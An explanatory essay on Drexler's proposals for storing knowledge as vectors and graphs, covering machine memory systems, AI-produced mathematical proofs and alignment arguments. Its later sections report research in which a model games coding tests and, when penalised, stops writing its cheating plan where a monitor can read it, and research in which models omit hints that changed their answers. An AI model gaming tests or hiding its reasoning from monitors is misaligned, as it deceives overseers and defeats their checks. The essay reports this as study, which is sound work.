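Developers have mostly chosen text for memory in applications. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) describes two systems, MemGPT and MemoryBank, that store facts as sentences and search them. Even some systems with vector memory keep part of their knowledge outside it. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) combines a language model with a vector memory but puts facts that may change in a separate list, where new entries take effect immediately.

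### Whether the links need to be stored

Graphs are useful when an answer depends on several facts. For example, the claim "The engineer who designed the bridge was born in Leeds" depends on two passages, one stating that Ann Shaw designed the bridge and another that Shaw was born in Leeds. The second doesn't mention the bridge, so a similarity search may rank it too low to retrieve. In a graph, a program can follow links from the bridge to Shaw and from Shaw to Leeds. Some RAG systems use graphs to find passages, as *MeMo* (2026) notes, but they then give the language model text to read.

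Fallahpour and colleagues used FactKG to compare Memorilla with a RAG system that retrieved 50 chunks for each claim. The RAG system scored 78.73% on claims that depended on one fact but only 51.75% on those that combined four. Nearly three-quarters of the claims had more than 50 chunks of evidence, so retrieval left out some of what the system needed.

Memorilla scored between 80% and 89% regardless of how many facts a claim combined, although its store is a plain set of embeddings with no links between them. The memory network determines which embeddings belong together when it reads them. KBLaM has no links between facts either. Each fact would make a natural edge in a graph, but Wang and colleagues treat the facts as independent so that they can add or remove one without changing the rest. They leave reasoning that chains several facts to future work.

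Two systems are not enough to show that graphs are unnecessary, and both used collections small enough for a network to process in full. With billions of items, stored links might be the only practical way to find the fourth fact in a chain. So far, though, the vectors in Drexler's proposal have worked without the graphs.

### One model's vectors, another model's noise

Hao and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which Pham and colleagues had models debate through embeddings. Yu and colleagues treat collaboration as one of seven main uses of latent space. Models could then skip the conversion into words and back, but this is difficult because separately trained models use different vectors for the same thing.

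A made-up example in two dimensions shows why. Model A represents "boy" as (1, 0) and "child" as (0.8, 0.6). Model B represents them as (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity between the two words is 0.8 in both models, so both represent the same relationship between the meanings. But if model B receives A's vector for "boy", that vector has a similarity of 0 with B's own "boy" and −0.6 with B's "child". Model B can't use the vector until it is rotated by 90 degrees.

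*MeMo* describes this dependence on one model as a general weakness of vector memories. Drexler answers in *LLMs and Beyond* that latent spaces can be shared or translated. He points to systems that already place images and text in matching spaces, and to the hypothesis that different networks come to represent the world in similar ways.

KBLaM is good evidence that translation between models' vectors can work. Its embeddings come from an OpenAI model and its language model from Meta, and its adapters learned to convert the OpenAI vectors into a form the Meta model can use. With one common store of vectors, each new model would need only its own adapter, and developers would not all have to use the same internal vectors.

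A store shared by many models at once is the central feature of Drexler's proposal, but as of October 2026 it had still not been shown to work. Fallahpour and colleagues used an embedding model and a language model from the same family, Alibaba's Qwen. They left other model families, and a store that serves several models, to future research.

### How Drexler revised the proposal

In 2023, Drexler thought the general picture in his 2019 report on AI services had held up well, but wrote that LLM technologies had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". He was referring to that report's picture of many specialised services, not retracting the QNR report, which he wrote when he already knew about GPT-3.

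Drexler revised the idea of QNRs in the two 2025 essays that propose Large Knowledge Models (LKMs). An LKM is a lasting external store that holds knowledge as embeddings and links it to its sources. Its basic unit is a bundle of embeddings that together represent a piece of knowledge. A language model would retrieve these bundles much as it now retrieves passages of text, which Drexler calls "latent-space RAG".

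Drexler keeps the core of the 2021 proposal, in which knowledge is stored as vectors outside the model and machines refine and add to it. He also repeats, almost word for word, the claim that embeddings are more expressive than text.

In a QNR, the graph serves as the grammar and so carries part of the meaning of every statement. Graphs have a much smaller role in *LLMs and Beyond*. Graph databases appear in a footnote as "natural complements" to vector databases, which are bad at keeping track of named people, places and things. Bundles can still refer to one another, but the Transformer that reads a bundle can infer how its parts fit together. Neither essay uses the term QNR.

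In 2021 Drexler described networks that would learn a new medium by translating text into it and back. By 2025 he was instead proposing an improvement to language models and RAG, which people were already using. The later plan is more practical and fits the experiments better, since KBLaM and Memorilla are both attempts to give an existing language model a memory of vectors.

Drexler also became less attached to vectors and graphs as the medium. *Large Knowledge Models* ends with a prediction that AI can produce far more trustworthy and accessible knowledge resources than any before, "whether or not" they follow his approach. A very good plain-text encyclopedia written and checked by machines would fulfil that prediction.

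### Complement or replacement

Drexler wrote in 2022 that QNR-based systems "could potentially complement or replace" foundation models. Nothing since then points towards replacement. Coconut starts from GPT-2, KBLaM from Llama 3 and Memorilla from Qwen3, and all three need a model that has already learned language from text. The 2025 essays suggest that language models with an LKM could be smaller, because the LKM would hold most of the knowledge, but they don't predict replacement.

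There is better evidence that vectors or graphs can complement text. On FactKG, 15.9% of the questions were answered correctly only by Memorilla and another 10.0% only by RAG, so a system that chose the right method for each question could beat both. In a text adventure game, Fallahpour and colleagues gave a language model the full written history of its moves, and its average success rate was 18.6%. Adding eight memory vectors raised the rate to 24.2%.

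These gains are for models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Leading models are much better at reading long texts, and they can search again when the first results are inadequate, so they have less to gain from a vector store. A vector store could still save time. With 512 documents to consult, Memorilla took 0.74 seconds to answer, while the same language model took 19.9 seconds to read everything and reply. If developers do add vector stores to widely used systems, the time saved is a more likely reason than the greater expressiveness that Drexler put first.

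## Adding to shared knowledge, and inspecting and correcting it

Drexler expected machines to write to the shared store of knowledge as well as read from it. In his 2021 report, he hoped that literate machines, which could assess what they read and could write things worth keeping, would organise and extend knowledge in fields from mathematics to medicine. He judged that the language models of the time could not do this reliably, a judgment that no longer holds for mathematics.

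### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published the proof as computer code with a four-page note, but no paper.

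The code is in Lean, a proof assistant that dates to 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). An author writes a theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language. A program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules.

Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read, yet the Lean community certified it within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four requirements:

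1. The statement is correct. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these checkers also have a proof of their own reliability: if set theory is sound, they never pass a false proof.

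The first requirement is harder to meet than it looks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives an example that resembles Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c if n is 3 or more, but the code in the example allows any natural number, which in Lean includes 0. The statement is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This mistake would be noticed, because no proof of the statement would compile. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because its proof would compile and pass the kernel.

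Other people and models soon built on the Riemann proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six checkers accepted it. Rubinstein is also writing a guide to the argument for human readers with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, which come from three companies. This is close to the cumulative reading and writing that Drexler described, but it needed no shared vector space because models from any company can read text.

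Human understanding has lagged behind. By 22 November the guide had reached 265 pages, and it still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a result because Lean has verified it is "basically an appeal to authority". That is fair, but this authority is unusually open, because Rubinstein published the scripts for the checks and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat them.

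### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is a harder test, because most of it has had much less checking. An unreleased model produced 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems in all and counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved.

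OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Machines that build on each other's work can accumulate mistakes as well as results.

None of the three had Lean code. About 45% of the 722 papers did, but Xena warns that having some code doesn't mean the result has been checked. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, covers only a corollary.

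For papers without code, readers had to rely on the English argument. In its notes on the collection, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warns that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Leech and colleagues counted 14 further papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. The three withdrawals came from one mistake, so they are a poor guide to how many errors remain.

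### Whether the medium or the checking made the difference

Readers can trust some of the 722 manuscripts more than others because of how they were checked. One model produced all of them, so differences in how it represented mathematics internally can't explain the difference in trust.

The medium still matters, because Lean makes such thorough checking possible. In Lean, two symbols either match or do not, and Drexler wanted to relax this strictness. Merging "nurse" with "health worker" at a similarity of 0.81 is a reasonable guess, which is often good enough for a short inference but not for a long one. Rubinstein's checks of the original proof covered 1,484,729 declarations, the definitions and results on which its theorems depend. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the probability that all were right would be only about 23%.

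Drexler's proposal includes formal reasoning. The prospectus lists "continuity" between informal, semi-formal and formal domains among the topics of the full report. The proposal also covers subjects that have no equivalent of Lean. No proof checker can establish whether a drug trial was conducted honestly or why a dynasty fell. In such fields, a system has to compare overlapping accounts, mark the faulty ones and write a better version, as Drexler's 2022 post suggests. The mathematical results are weak evidence that machines can do this, since mathematics is unusually easy to check.

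Even in mathematics, people still have to do some of the checking. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in the subject. The formal statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large formalisation effort but warns that a badly run one would probably do "lasting damage".

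### More papers than people can assess

arXiv, the largest server for research papers that have not yet been through peer review, shows what happens when writing gets cheaper and assessment doesn't. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The submissions of September 2026 also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or more than one for every five papers.

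From 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris presents the cap as a temporary measure while arXiv improves its moderation. The science blogger telescoper (2026) blames AI for most of the growth in submissions and for a flood of "boilerplate papers", and points out that large collaborations can avoid the limit by taking turns to submit. Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*, discusses the cap as part of a wider debate about protecting the quality of the scientific literature.

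The submission figures show that assessment has become the scarce resource. They don't prove that the additional papers are bad, and arXiv permits authors to use AI as a tool. But a machine that writes papers and doesn't assess them makes the shortage worse, so Drexler was right to include assessment in his definition of literacy.

### The case for safer systems

Drexler's 2022 post argues that QNRs could also help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

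The first argument is about interpretability, or how well people can understand what a system represents. If training produces a graph of separate parts, each part will tend to have its own meaning, and each link will represent a distinct relationship. Some QNRs could stay close enough to language that a network could translate them into words, though some meaning would be lost. In the worst case Drexler thought plausible, people could still recognise the topic of a representation ("stars, not molecules; humans, not trees") but not what it conveyed about it.

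Separate parts would also be easier to correct. Drexler compared correcting them to "editing a set of statements". Suppose that a hospital's pharmacy, triage and discharge systems all look up the safe dose of a drug in one store. Changing that entry would correct all three systems without retraining any of them. Plain-text stores already allow this, as with the railway handbook.

One of Drexler's footnotes reveals a weakness in the argument. He wrote that a system can rely on a store "without constantly consulting it", because a network can absorb the contents for everyday use. If the pharmacy system had absorbed the old dose, it might keep recommending that dose after staff had corrected the store. Editing an external store is therefore a less reliable way to correct a model that draws more of its knowledge from its weights.

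Finally, Drexler suggested that AI systems could learn about human values from history, fiction, court records and philosophy, and use what they learned to predict how people would react to an action. The resulting model of human concerns would include disagreements and inconsistencies, and an agent could consult it when choosing between plans. He acknowledged that what people say can differ from what they mean, and from what they would think after more reflection.

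### Hidden computation

A commenter on the post doubted that a readable medium would make the whole system readable, and called the problem "conservation of computation". A network left to itself will probably learn complicated representations because they are useful. The commenter inferred that if developers make the network store knowledge as simple graphs of understandable pieces, and it performs just as well as before, the complicated part has moved into whatever they left unconstrained. As training becomes more powerful, it will get better at finding such places.

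In the hospital example, staff might be able to read every fact in the store but not see how the triage network weighs those facts when it decides which patient to treat first. They could therefore inspect the whole store and still miss a dangerous bias in the network.

Drexler replied that the objection assumes a single agent with a single search process behind it. He expected many systems to learn different tasks in parallel. Driving, housecleaning and managing a factory require different skills, and none requires deep knowledge of quantum physics. Each system would have enough capacity for its own task, "but not orders of magnitude more than necessary". It would take the rest of its knowledge from the shared store or pass hard problems to other services.

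This only partly answers the objection. A small network with a narrow task has less capacity for hidden computation, and a shared store would let people inspect much of what it relies on. But the objection applies to any trained network that does something useful with what it reads, not just to a single agent, and Drexler agreed that such systems would contain opaque networks. The hard problems would also go to the most capable services, where hidden computation matters most. Developers have mostly built large general models, which have far more capacity than any one task needs.

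An experiment at OpenAI supports the commenter's prediction. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote down its plan to cheat, so a second model could catch it by reading its reasoning. When the researchers penalised such plans during training, the model cheated less at first. With more training, it kept cheating but stopped writing the plan down. The model reasoned in text, not in a QNR, but constraining the readable part had the effect the commenter predicted.

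### Features in ordinary language models

Researchers have also found readable structure in models that nobody designed to be readable. They look for features, which are directions in a model's latent space that correspond to recognisable concepts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues trained a more readable network to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku and mapped how the features influenced one another.

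The researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The map showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that the features helped cause the answer rather than merely accompanying it.

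The map looks rather like a small QNR, with meaningful vectors joined by links. But the researchers extracted it after training, and the model did not store it for anyone to use. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the maps include "error" nodes for computation that the features don't capture. This roughly matches the commenter's expectation that access to a network's own representations would give a useful broad picture but no detailed guarantees. The 2026 work by Gurnee and colleagues on reasoning that never appears in a model's output adds to these findings.

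### Reasoning that people can read

The easiest way to inspect a current model's reasoning is to read what it writes before it answers. Drexler's 2022 post does not discuss this method, which depends on models using human language for their intermediate steps.

A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. A monitor can still be useful with an incomplete record, especially on hard tasks, where a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing out its steps.

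If models reasoned in vectors, as Coconut does, people would lose even this partial view, which is why GPT-6 Astra's looping alarmed safety researchers. QNRs could be less opaque, since Drexler wanted to train networks to translate them back into language. But people would then be relying on the translating network to leave nothing important out, so QNRs could be harder to inspect than the text they were meant to replace.

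### Learning values and acting on them

Language models learned a lot about human values from reading, much as Drexler hoped, and in 2023 he said that they provide models of human approval. But predicting what people would approve of is a different skill from acting on those predictions, which developers still have to train models to do.

Anthropic's research shows that such training can work surprisingly well. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is very different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. Both methods are close to Drexler's idea of learning values by reading.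 Training on cases that resembled the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits.

In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.
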